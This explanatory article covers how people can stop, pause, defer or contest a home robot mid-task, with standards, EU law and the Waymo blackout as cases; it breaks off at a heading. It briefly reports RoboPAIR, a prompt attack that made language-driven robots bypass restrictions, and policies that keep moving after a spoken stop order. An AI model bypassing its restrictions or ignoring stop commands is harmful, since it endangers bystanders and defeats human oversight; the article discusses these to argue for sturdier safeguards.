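# Deferring, contesting and qualifying a robot's actions while it works

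## What it means to intervene while a robot is acting

People near a working robot sometimes want to change what it is doing before it has finished. An intervention is anything a person does during a task for that purpose, such as speaking to the robot, pushing its arm, tapping on a phone or pressing the emergency button. Roboticists have studied interventions mostly as a control problem, asking how quickly and smoothly the robot can respond. Lawyers and designers have asked when people may challenge a machine's decision and who then owes them an answer. Both questions arise at once when the robot is moving and holding something.

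Suppose a home robot is carrying a full pot of hot soup from the stove to the table because its owner asked for it. A guest is sitting at the table and a child is playing on the floor. Somebody might say "stop", or "not yet" because the table is still covered in homework, or "not that way" because the route passes the child. Someone else might accept the delivery "only if you go slower", or say "I'm not sure that handle will hold". The guest, watching the pot come down beside an elbow, might ask "why there?"

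"Not yet" defers. To defer is to postpone an action or a decision without cancelling it, so the soup is still coming and the robot has to do something sensible with the pot in the meantime. "Only if you go slower" qualifies: the speaker accepts the action, but with a condition. "I'm not sure that handle will hold" qualifies too, since it lets the action go ahead with a stated doubt. The remaining two contest. To contest is to challenge a decision as wrong and to require the system to answer or change it; "not that way" demands the change and "why there?" demands the answer. A bare "stop" does none of this. It halts the motion and leaves open whether the soup was early, too fast or headed for the wrong place. (Engineers also distinguish several categories of stop, by what happens to the power in the motors.)

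A robot can handle one kind of intervention well and have no means of handling another. In a continuous physical task such as carrying soup, the robot keeps moving or bearing a load, so waiting has effects of its own. A loan application can sit in a tray overnight, but a robot told "not yet" halfway across the kitchen is still holding several litres of near-boiling liquid.

People have plenty of reason to intervene while a home robot is working. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports results from the robot maker Figure, whose humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted only if the robot finished the whole job. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. This is quick progress,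 but the robots still failed to finish more than four trials in ten, on chores where mistakes do little harm.

The person who commands the robot may not be the person its movement affects. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) similarly divide the people involved in automated decisions into "human controllers", who run a system and answer for its performance, and "decision subjects", who live with the result. In the kitchen, the owner is roughly the controller. The guest and the child are subjects, because the soup would land on them if it spilled. They have no account on the robot's app and may not know what it will respond to.

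Giving every speaker the same authority does not solve the problem. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots built around large AI models, describes RoboPAIR, an automated attack that used prompts to get three language-driven systems, including a commercial four-legged robot, to bypass their restrictions in every scenario its makers tested. A sensible design might let anyone stop the soup delivery but only the owner redirect it to another room. Under that rule, a guest could interrupt the robot but could not contest what it was doing.

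### Where an intervention enters the machine

The effect of saying "slower" to a robot depends on which part of the robot receives it. Qin and colleagues describe current systems as a stack of three layers. The top layer is a planner, usually a large model that handles both images and text, which picks the steps, such as lifting the pot, carrying it to the table and setting it down. The middle layer is a learned policy, typically a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The bottom layer is conventional control software that converts those movements into commands for the joints. Many robots also have a safety circuit outside this stack, which is separate hardware that can cut or limit motor power whatever the software is doing.

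The layers run at very different speeds. In Figure's earlier Helix system, the upper model updated 7 to 9 times a second and the policy beneath it 200 times. Another design in the survey pairs a planner running twice a second with a policy running at 30 updates a second. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a study of such two-level systems, describes a planner that takes the overall task *I* and an observation *o* and chooses a short instruction *l*. The VLA then takes *l* and the latest observation and produces an action *a*. The VLA keeps using the same *l* until the planner replaces it, so someone who talks to the planner changes *I* but does not change the arm's behaviour until the planner issues a new *l*.

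How long a robot takes to respond to an interjection is a design choice. Hi Robot, one of the systems in the survey, issues a new instruction about once a second, or immediately when a user interjects. Agentic GR00T 2 consults its planner after the robot releases an object, after a check confirms that a step is complete, or after 45 seconds without either. On that schedule alone, a correction such as "not that way" could go unheeded until the robot had finished the action the user wanted to change.

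The form of the message between layers also matters, because a route is much easier to contest if the system represents it explicitly. Some planners pass down a path or a set of waypoints, which a person could inspect and redraw. Helix passes down a single vector of numbers that no bystander could read. According to Qin and colleagues, such vectors carry more information than text, paths or waypoints but are harder to monitor.

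The kitchen remarks enter at different layers of the robot's system. "Not yet" and "why there?" belong with the planner, the only layer that represents the order of steps and the choice of destination. "Slower" could go to the planner as a sentence or to the control software as a speed limit, which is far quicker. A push on the arm reaches the control software first, through the forces at the joints. An emergency button acts on the safety circuit and bypasses every layer above it, so the stop doesn't take into account that the robot is holding soup.

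The policy layer adds another delay. A VLA usually predicts an action chunk, a short run of movements for the robot to carry out, and starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still working through the current one. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a robot that continues with the remaining actions of the old chunk during the 80 milliseconds the model needs to compute the new one. Freezing the robot during each computation would make its motion jerky and, as *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out, limit control to the speed of the model. But when the robot keeps moving, some of the movements a person wants to change are already on their way to the motors, and several newer methods deliberately hold those movements fixed so that the next chunk joins on smoothly.

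### The timing budget

These delays add up to a distance. Before an intervention takes effect the robot travels

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to express + time to interpret + time to switch) + braking distance

The first two times are the person's, and the next two are the machine's. In this example, a robot walks at 0.25 m/s, a slow indoor pace, and the times are assumed to total two seconds, divided as in the table. For the last row, the robot is assumed to slow at 0.5 m/s². Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or about 6 centimetres.

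| Stage | Assumed time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the problem | 0.5 s | 12.5 cm |
| They say "stop, not that way" | 0.7 s | 17.5 cm |
| The robot interprets the words | 0.5 s | 12.5 cm |
| The new behaviour replaces the old | 0.3 s | 7.5 cm |
| Braking | 0.5 s | 6 cm |

That makes half a metre before braking and about 56 centimetres after it. If the child was sitting half a metre ahead when the guest first noticed, the robot reaches the child.

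The human rows are guesses, but researchers have measured parts of the machine's share. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, define reaction time as the interval between a sudden event and the robot's response to it, and show that it has no single value. An event that occurs just before the model starts a computation waits only for that computation. One that occurs just after has to wait for the next computation to start and finish. Since events arrive at random, the delay is spread evenly between those two extremes, and for a robot that keeps moving while it computes the average is

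average reaction time = computing time + ½ × time spent executing each chunk

The tests covered two VLAs on two graphics cards, with the robot taking 30 actions a second and using as few actions from each chunk as the hardware allowed. The widely used model π0.5 had an average delay of 130 milliseconds on the faster card and 470 on the slower one. Average delays across all set-ups ranged from 78 milliseconds, with the paper's own speed-up method, to 799 milliseconds, for a robot that paused to compute. At soup-carrying speed, the robot would move between 2 and 20 centimetres in that time. Using so few actions from each chunk kept the delays short. If π0.5 on the faster card executed 25 actions from each chunk instead of three, the same formula would give an average delay of about half a second and a worst case of 0.9 seconds.

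Robots can take longer to respond to spoken instructions than to what their cameras show. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the part of the model that handles meaning refreshes three to five times a second, while the part that produces movement runs at every control step, using the last completed refresh. An instruction that arrives just after a refresh has begun must wait for that refresh and the next to finish, which takes between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds, plus the time needed for speech recognition. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) provides similar evidence. A full pass through its models took 103 to 243 milliseconds depending on their size, and all the growth came from the vision-language part, which went from 53 to 193 milliseconds. The system lets movements go ahead without waiting for that part, which helps the robot respond faster to a sliding pot but does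 little to speed up its response to a person speaking.

The switching stage ends when the robot's motion changes, which may be after the software accepts the command. Qin and colleagues warn that a robot may still be moving after it receives a stop request, and that a planner needs feedback on the robot's actual state before it plans further.

A robot carrying a pot of soup can stop in a shorter distance by braking harder, but it is more likely to spill the soup. When the pot slows down, the surface of the liquid tilts at an angle whose tangent is the deceleration divided by gravity. In a pot 24 centimetres wide, braking at 0.5 m/s² raises the soup about 6 millimetres at the front rim. Braking at 2 m/s² stops the robot nearly 5 centimetres sooner but raises the soup about 2.5 centimetres, enough to spill from a full pot even without sloshing.

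Slowing the robot works better, because it reduces the distance travelled during every stage. At 0.1 m/s the robot moves only 20 centimetres in the two seconds, though it then takes 40 seconds instead of 16 to walk to the table. An argument also takes much longer than a command. A guest who asks "why there?", listens to the answer and objects to it could easily use ten seconds, and a robot that kept walking at the original pace would cover two and a half of its four metres in that time.

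### Where contestability comes from

The idea that people should be able to contest a machine's decisions comes from research and law on automated decisions in areas such as benefits, loans, hiring and the removal of social media posts, not from work on robots. Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision", but does not specify how.

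In 2019 the Australian government sought public comment on a draft AI ethics framework that had contestability as one of its eight principles. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 116 published submissions and found that 65 mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or similar ideas. A majority of the 65 treated contesting as an appeal made after the decision, and they proposed using the bodies that already review human decisions, such as complaints departments, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts. Only a couple considered how someone might contest a decision inside the AI system itself. The sample leaned towards universities and companies, so it does not represent public opinion, but it includes many of the organisations likely to have to run such procedures.

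Lyons and colleagues were not much reassured by what they found. Their main example is robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used for four years to match welfare payments against tax returns and send people demands for money. Individuals could go to a tribunal, and some had their debts overturned, but the system kept running until a class action forced the government to concede that it was unlawful. Many people never appeal even when they can. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey of social media users in which 245 had chosen not to appeal against a moderation decision, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no reply.

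Some scholars had already argued for starting earlier. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, proposed "contestability by design", which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, added that contesting a decision requires arguments about the case at hand, and therefore someone who will respond to them. Human intervention or general opposition to the result is not enough. On this view, a human-in-the-loop design, in which a person must or may act before or during a system's decision, does not by itself make the decision contestable.

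In 2022, Alfrink and colleagues combined this work into a framework of five system features and six development practices. They briefly define contestable AI as a system "responsive to human intervention throughout the system lifecycle". *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), a later study of parking enforcement, repeats this definition and adds that such a system establishes a "procedural relationship" between decision subjects and human controllers. One of the five features, interactive control over automated decisions, would cover a person who says "not that way" and gets another route. However, the framework offers this feature mainly to controllers, and only in some cases to the people affected.

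Accounts from 2026 still lean towards slow routes, and hardly anyone in them contests a decision in the seconds while a machine carries it out. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look", with an impartial reviewer and defined timelines. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which examines real disputes, reports that affected individuals file class actions, approach regulators and run media campaigns. Some of the disputes it covers began before any harm, as boycotts or dissent among staff.

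Little is lost if a parking fine can be contested only after it is issued. In Amsterdam, cars with cameras scan number plates, and a human inspector reviews the photographs. The car's owner has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the evidence. If the appeal succeeds, the city cancels the fine and the owner is more or less where they started.

The submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied describe a fixed order of events: a decision is made, and the person learns of it, receives an explanation, contests it and obtains a review. This order is difficult to apply to the robot carrying soup, because it is hard even to say what the decision was. During a 16-second walk, a robot that starts a new chunk after every three actions makes about 160 predictions, and nobody receives notice of any of them. The three remedies named in the submissions, which are a new decision, compensation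 and reversal of the effects, also fit poorly. A new decision can govern where the robot puts the next pot, and compensation may pay for the carpet and, in some fashion, for a burn. But a spill cannot be reversed, and reversal is what makes an appeal against a fine worthwhile.

An appeal the next morning could get the robot's route changed permanently, which a shouted "not that way" may not do, but it comes too late to replace the shout. Alfrink and colleagues developed their framework for settings where human intervention is not very urgent. They write that it probably does not cover cases such as shared control of autonomous vehicles, in which a person and a machine steer together.

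## Stopping and pausing a moving robot

A stop can interrupt a robot in the middle of a 16-second walk, when an appeal would come too late. Nearly every commercial robot has a stop function, and engineers have standardised it in more detail than any other intervention. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by how the machine comes to rest and what happens to its motor power. ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for industrial robots, classifies them by purpose.

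### Three ways of coming to rest

The *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, explains how the three stop categories of IEC 60204-1 apply to an arm. In a category 0 stop, power to the motors goes off at once and every joint brakes as fast as it can. The arm may leave its programmed path as it stops. Universal Robots uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related controls develop a fault, because the controller may then not be able to steer the arm to a halt.

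In a category 1 stop, the controller slows the arm along its programmed path, and the power goes off only once the arm has stopped. A category 2 stop begins the same way, but the power stays on so that the motors can hold the arm in place, and the safety system monitors whether it stays there.

Suppose first that the soup robot has a wheeled base, so it cannot easily fall over, and is rolling at 0.25 m/s. A category 0 stop locks its wheels and arms in a small fraction of a second. Soup 12 centimetres deep in a pot 24 centimetres across sloshes about twice a second, so such an abrupt stop acts on it like a knock. By the standard theory of sloshing in a round tank, a wave rises about 3 centimetres up the front wall, enough to spill over the rim if the pot is full. The pot may also tip, because the shoulder, elbow and wrist may not stop at the same moment.

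A robot that loses power may drop the pot, because some grippers need power to stay closed. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, quotes ISO guidance that loss of power should not lead to loss of the load.

A category 1 stop disturbs the soup far less. When the robot brakes gently, at 0.5 m/s², the soup rises about a centimetre, including sloshing. Then the power goes off, and the robot stands in the kitchen with a hot pot in its locked arms until someone restarts it or takes the pot away. After a category 2 stop, the robot can hold the pot level while somebody clears the homework, and then carry on. But this uses some battery charge, heats the motors somewhat, and keeps them live close to people.

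### Emergency, protective and normal stops

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, because something dangerous is happening. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, which both end with the power off.

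A protective stop usually starts automatically, when a scanner, a light curtain or a gate switch detects a person. Under ISO's definition, as reproduced by the OPC Foundation, an industry body for machine communication, this stop "retains the programme logic to facilitate a restart", so the robot keeps its place in the job. A normal stop is for routine use, such as at the end of a shift.

The normal stop is new to the ISO 10218 series. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, gives two reasons for it in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The robot should be able to stop without unintentionally releasing its load, and the function should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. An annex to the European edition, CEN's *Robotics* (2025), supports part of this account by matching the new clause to a requirement for a normal stop that was already in the EU's Machinery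 Directive. ISO's list of the main changes does not mention the normal stop, so the point about misuse rests on Umbreit. It is plausible, because people will press the emergency stop at the end of every shift if it is the only convenient way to stop a machine.

The second part of ISO 10218 also sets default levels of reliability. According to Umbreit's table, an emergency stop must reach performance level c and a protective stop the stricter level d, which permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The emergency stop can have the lower rating because it backs up the automatic protection.

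None of this binds the maker of a home robot, for whom the three stops are only a well-tested model. The first part of the ISO standard excludes consumer products, along with the hazards of moving platforms and of inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal and acid. Near-boiling soup is close to that kind of load. Manufacturers of factory robots have a strong reason to comply, because since September 2026 the European editions have carried a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Directive.

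### What a pause costs

Restarting a robot after an emergency stop is slower by design than stopping it. Someone first has to release the button, which latches when pressed, and releasing it must not set the machine moving. Someone then has to reset the safety system and, after that, give a separate command to start. ISO 10218 has a clause on the "restart interlock", which keeps a stopped robot from moving until a person has deliberately allowed it. This precaution is sound because whoever pressed the button may still be within reach of the arm or underneath it.

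The procedure suits an accident but is poorly suited to a short delay. Suppose the owner wants 20 seconds to clear the table and the only control within reach is the red button. Pressing it stops the robot and cuts its power. The owner clears the table, walks over, releases the button, checks that the child is out of the way, resets the system, waits for the motors to power up and tells the robot to continue. If the software has lost track of the task, the robot is holding a pot that it has no record of picking up. A guest could press the button but may not know how to restart the robot, and so might reasonably decide not to press it.

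The monitored standstill is the nearest thing to a pause in ISO 10218. The motors stay powered while the safety system monitors whether the robot stays put. *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (Wiley Industry News, 2025) reports that the American version of the standard also replaced the older term, which called this function a stop. The new name is more accurate because something else brings the robot to rest. The function then makes it reasonable for a person to stand beside the robot without a full shutdown.

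According to KAN (2023), the German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation, the revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 requires an emergency stop and a three-position enabling button on any portable control that can start motion, including smartphones and tablets. The enabling button allows movement only while the user holds it in the middle position, and an ordinary touchscreen has no such switch. A phone app with a "resume" button would therefore fall under the requirement, but one that could only pause the soup robot would not.

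### Robots that fall over when they lose power

This section has so far assumed that a robot without power stays where it is, which may not hold if the soup robot has legs. Prather and Keller point out that existing robot safety standards make the same assumption without stating it, because they were written with fixed or statically stable machines in mind. A fixed arm with its joints braked and its power off is in a safe state, meaning that it can stay that way without causing harm. A humanoid in the same condition may fall over, and the study group advises assuming that any locked pose is unstable.

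A body stands without effort only while its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. A walking robot on one foot has a small polygon and is moving across it. If all its joints lock at that moment, it tips over its toes when its centre of mass is closer to the front edge of the foot than

tipping margin = speed × √(height of centre of mass ÷ gravity)

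With a centre of mass 0.9 metres up and a speed of 0.25 m/s, the margin is about 7.6 centimetres. A robot that walks as people do moves its centre of mass past the standing foot at every step, so it will fall if it freezes at the wrong moment. A slow shuffle with both feet mostly on the floor can avoid this. The fall takes little more than a second, and this robot would also throw the soup it is carrying. The humanoids in the study group's survey average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and the group warns that a falling one could trap a pet or a toddler underneath.

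A category 0 stop is dangerous for a walking robot, and a category 1 stop is safe only if the robot reaches a pose it can hold without power before the power is cut. A category 2 stop can work while the robot is standing, because the balance controller keeps running, but the robot is still balancing rather than at rest. It may need to take another step or two before it can stand in place. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, for a four-legged robot, tells users to allow up to about a metre for a safety-related stop on flat ground, and more on slopes or uneven floors. The robot's emergency button is on its rear, which is inconvenient for a seated guest.

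Prather and Keller's report proposes an example scale for classifying robots by what they do when someone presses the emergency stop or the power fails. The scale is not a requirement. The last column of this table applies the scale to the soup.

| Level | The robot's response | With the soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses all power immediately | Collapses with the pot |
| 1 | Brakes its joints | Freezes, and may topple in mid-step |
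| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Tips the pot as it folds |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings, then plans and moves to a safe state | Steps away from the child and puts the pot down |
| 3-1 | Does the same even after losing its main power source | Puts the pot down on reserve power |
| 4 | Always operates so that a failure endangers nobody nearby | Walks so that any fall would be away from the child |

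Most people would want Level 3, but it is much harder to certify. Safety standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards, and a robot that swings an arm or takes a step to keep its balance may introduce one. The usual reliability ratings are also a poor fit because they measure failures per hour, and a robot can fail to recover its balance on a wet floor even when every component is working. Prather and Keller found no standard test for whether a balance function is good enough. They conclude that manufacturers can reduce the risk of a fall but cannot eliminate it. For a kitchen robot, the simplest remedy may be a wheeled base.

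A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is being drafted. According to BSI, the British standards body, the project began because the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. The document was still a working draft in June 2025, but ISO now lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means that consultation has begun. A draft for public enquiry normally comes next, so manufacturers do not yet have a finished standard to build to. According to DIN, the German standards body, the project for a European edition started in January 2026.

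Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will not cover the soup robot. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out dangerous loads, using the same wording as ISO 10218. For robots used elsewhere, it refers to standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. That standard requires designers to minimise instability, but Prather and Keller note that it does not address machines that balance themselves.

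### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to overrule high-risk AI systems as well as stop them. High-risk systems are the category under the strictest rules short of a ban. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, a provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. With the same qualification, they must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

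The last phrase matters most for a robot. Cutting the power satisfies it for a fixed arm but not for a humanoid in mid-step. The OPC Foundation's glossary defines a safe state as one "free of hazards", and by that definition a wheeled robot that stops while holding a pot of hot soup over a child's head has not reached one. The power to override an output goes further than a stop and could cover an instruction such as "not that way". But that power belongs to the people assigned to oversee the system, so the guest does not have it. The owner is not much better off, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity.

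Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, such as those in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those classed as high-risk through product safety law. It also moved machinery to a list of products to which the Act mostly does not apply directly. For robots that count as machinery, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the successor to the Machinery Directive, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of these robots will therefore find the substance of Article 14 in machinery law, though the wording may differ.

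It is uncertain whether the soup robot would count as high-risk. AI can fall into that category by being a safety component, and the recitals of the 2026 regulation exclude from that definition AI whose only purpose is user assistance, automation or convenience, which may describe carrying soup. However, *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide to the changes by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that AI can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A model that steers a pot of near-boiling liquid past a child arguably qualifies on that basis.

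### The case for a blunt stop

Despite its defects, a stop that cuts or limits motor power belongs on the robot because it needs no interpretation. The guest does not have to know the robot's name, speak its language or explain what is wrong. The circuit also works independently of the learned model, which may be what has failed. Some policies keep a robot moving after a spoken order to stay still, and the prompts that defeated the language-driven robots in the RoboPAIR attack would have no effect on a switch in the power supply. Engineers can test such a circuit and estimate its failure rate, which nobody can yet do for a robot's understanding of "not that way".

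Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the robot safety company FORT Robotics, argues for moving away from blunt stops in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. Bivans complains that present safety systems have too little information about the robot's state, surroundings and goals, so they default to the worst case and shut everything down. Bivans proposes a graded system that would slow, reroute or pause the robot before resorting to a full stop. FORT has a commercial interest here, but the IEEE group makes the same argument about falling humanoids. However, each added grade depends on the robot perceiving its situation correctly, and the blunt stop is there for when it doesn't. A sensible robot would have both, using the graded responses first and keeping the blunt stop as a backup.

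A plain stop loses some of its advantage on a legged robot. A humanoid needs working sensors, motors and balance software to stop without falling, so its stop button can't simply cut the power. The button can still be independent of the model that interprets speech and chooses actions. If a separate controller handles balance, the button can signal that controller to make the robot stand still or crouch, whatever the rest of the software is doing. This stop still depends on more of the robot than a simple switch would, so the manufacturer has more to prove.

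A stop does not convey a reason to any robot, so a wish for a short delay, an objection to the route and a doubt about the handle all halt the delivery in the same way. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes a partial remedy for factories, where engineers would define approved exit states in advance, so that withdrawing a robot's permission to act triggers a suitable response. In a kitchen, that could mean putting the pot down on the nearest clear counter. The robot would still have no information about why someone had stopped it, so if the owner restarts it with its programme intact, as a protective stop allows, it may set off again along the same route past the child.

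## Approval before action, veto windows and remote confirmation

A stop halts a robot that has already begun to act. Designers can also involve a person earlier by having the robot announce its next action, which the person can then accept or refuse. The soup robot might say "ready to lift the pot" and wait for a yes. It might say "putting the pot beside the guest in five seconds" and go ahead unless somebody objects, which is called a veto window. Or it might say nothing and carry the soup while the owner watches, ready to step in. All three are human-in-the-loop designs, but they require very different things of the person.

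### Levels of automation

Engineers often compare such designs on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Signals travel slowly through water, so an operator on a ship could not guide an underwater robot's every movement and had to leave some decisions to the machine. In the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens used in 2000, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level 7, it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8, it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9, only if its program calls for it. At level 10, it acts and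 ignores the person.

| Design | Level | If the person stays silent | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | 5 | The robot waits | A decision before anything happens, and the work of answering every time |
| Act unless vetoed | 6 | The robot acts when the time runs out | A chance to refuse, for anyone who notices the announcement |
| Act under supervision | About 7 | The robot is already acting | A view of the action and a way to interrupt it |

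Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of silence. The owner may be in the next room, the guest may not have heard and the child may be too young to object. If nobody answers, a level 5 robot keeps holding the pot, while a level 6 robot puts it down beside the guest's elbow.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that a single level of automation is not enough to describe a whole machine. They divided its work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, each of which can have its own level. The soup robot could judge by itself whether the table is clear, ask where to put the pot and then walk there unaided. They recommended that designers first consider how a level affects the person's workload, awareness and skill, and then consider the machine's reliability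 and the consequences of its errors. They advised caution about highly automating decisions when a wrong one would have serious consequences.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also object to ranking AI systems on a single scale of autonomy. They separate a system's authority from how directly its actions affect the world and how hard those effects are to reverse. A robot that needs permission for every action can still do more damage than a program that acts freely in a simulator.

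Approval is practical only for large steps. If each approval takes five seconds, approving the lift, the walk and the set-down adds 15 seconds to the job. Approving each of the roughly 160 predictions the policy makes during the walk would take more than 13 minutes.

A veto window need not delay the robot, because it can keep walking while the window is open. At 0.25 m/s it covers 1.25 metres in a five-second window, so it loses no time if it announces the spot at least that far from the table. But "putting the pot to the left of the guest" takes about three seconds to say, which leaves the guest two seconds to picture the result and object. The designer also has to decide what the robot does after a veto, since it may have no other spot for the soup and have to keep holding it.

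### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis use remote approval on public roads. They drive themselves, but when a car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, a person at a screen who may be in another country. The car usually drives on after the agent answers. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents do not monitor the cars continuously or steer them, and the software can reject their advice. A car therefore works at a high level of automation most of the time and drops to level 5 when it needs confirmation.

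Fortune reported that a substation fire on Saturday 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but some cars also requested a confirmation check before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It also acknowledges a "concentrated spike" in requests. The spike created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

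Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. It reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for some hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 p.m. the requests rose well above normal, responses slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking the cars or recalling them to the depot.

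Over those eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two for every car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the others by hand. Unanswered checks did not cause all of these stops, since the figure includes ordinary traffic delays. Waymo also says it cannot always tell afterwards whether a car that received advice had needed it. The company had at first refused to give the number. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a hearing on 9 January at which Waymo's representative cited trade secrets.

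The city's account is harsher. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At 2:20 p.m., well before the surge that Waymo describes, the first fire crew to reach the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other units in. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars obstructed public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

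That evening, city dispatchers trying to report cars that were waiting for agents called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Incident reports peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. SFMTA cautions that the city does not keep its records for this purpose, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

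Waymo's accounts suggest that the queue was the cause, but outsiders at first suspected other causes. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), several experts guessed that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the agents. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, added that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice or that the company might have managed the requests badly.

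### How a queue of requests grows

Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty that evening or how long each check took, so the figures in this example are invented. Twenty agents who take 30 seconds over each check can clear 40 checks a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting. In general,

queue = (requests per minute − checks cleared per minute) × minutes elapsed

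waiting time = queue ÷ checks cleared per minute

A car that joins behind those 200 waits five minutes. California counts a stop at two minutes, and the wait reaches that length when 80 cars are queued, which happens after four minutes.

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 20 a minute after the ten-minute surge, the agents need another ten minutes to clear the cars already waiting. Adding ten agents during the surge would stop the queue from growing but would not shorten it.

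A company can run this system for years without noticing the problem. With the same 20 agents and 30 requests a minute arriving at random, the standard formula for call centres gives an average wait of about one second. The average rises to about 23 seconds at 38 requests a minute, and above 40 the queue keeps growing. Ordinary requests, such as those caused by an oddly parked lorry, arrive independently through the day, but a blackout makes hundreds of cars send requests at once, a surge that a staffing plan based on average demand will miss.

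Unlike callers, waiting cars also take up road space. Smith points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the agents may have needed to free particular cars first. If they answered requests strictly in order of arrival, they could leave the car at the front of a jam waiting while they dealt with those stuck behind it. Smith warns that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of agents would explain.

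When an owner answers a home robot's questions, only one or two are waiting at a time. A manufacturer that offered remote confirmation to thousands of homes would face Waymo's problem of many requests arriving at once, for example if a power cut at dinner time darkened many kitchens.

### What Waymo changed

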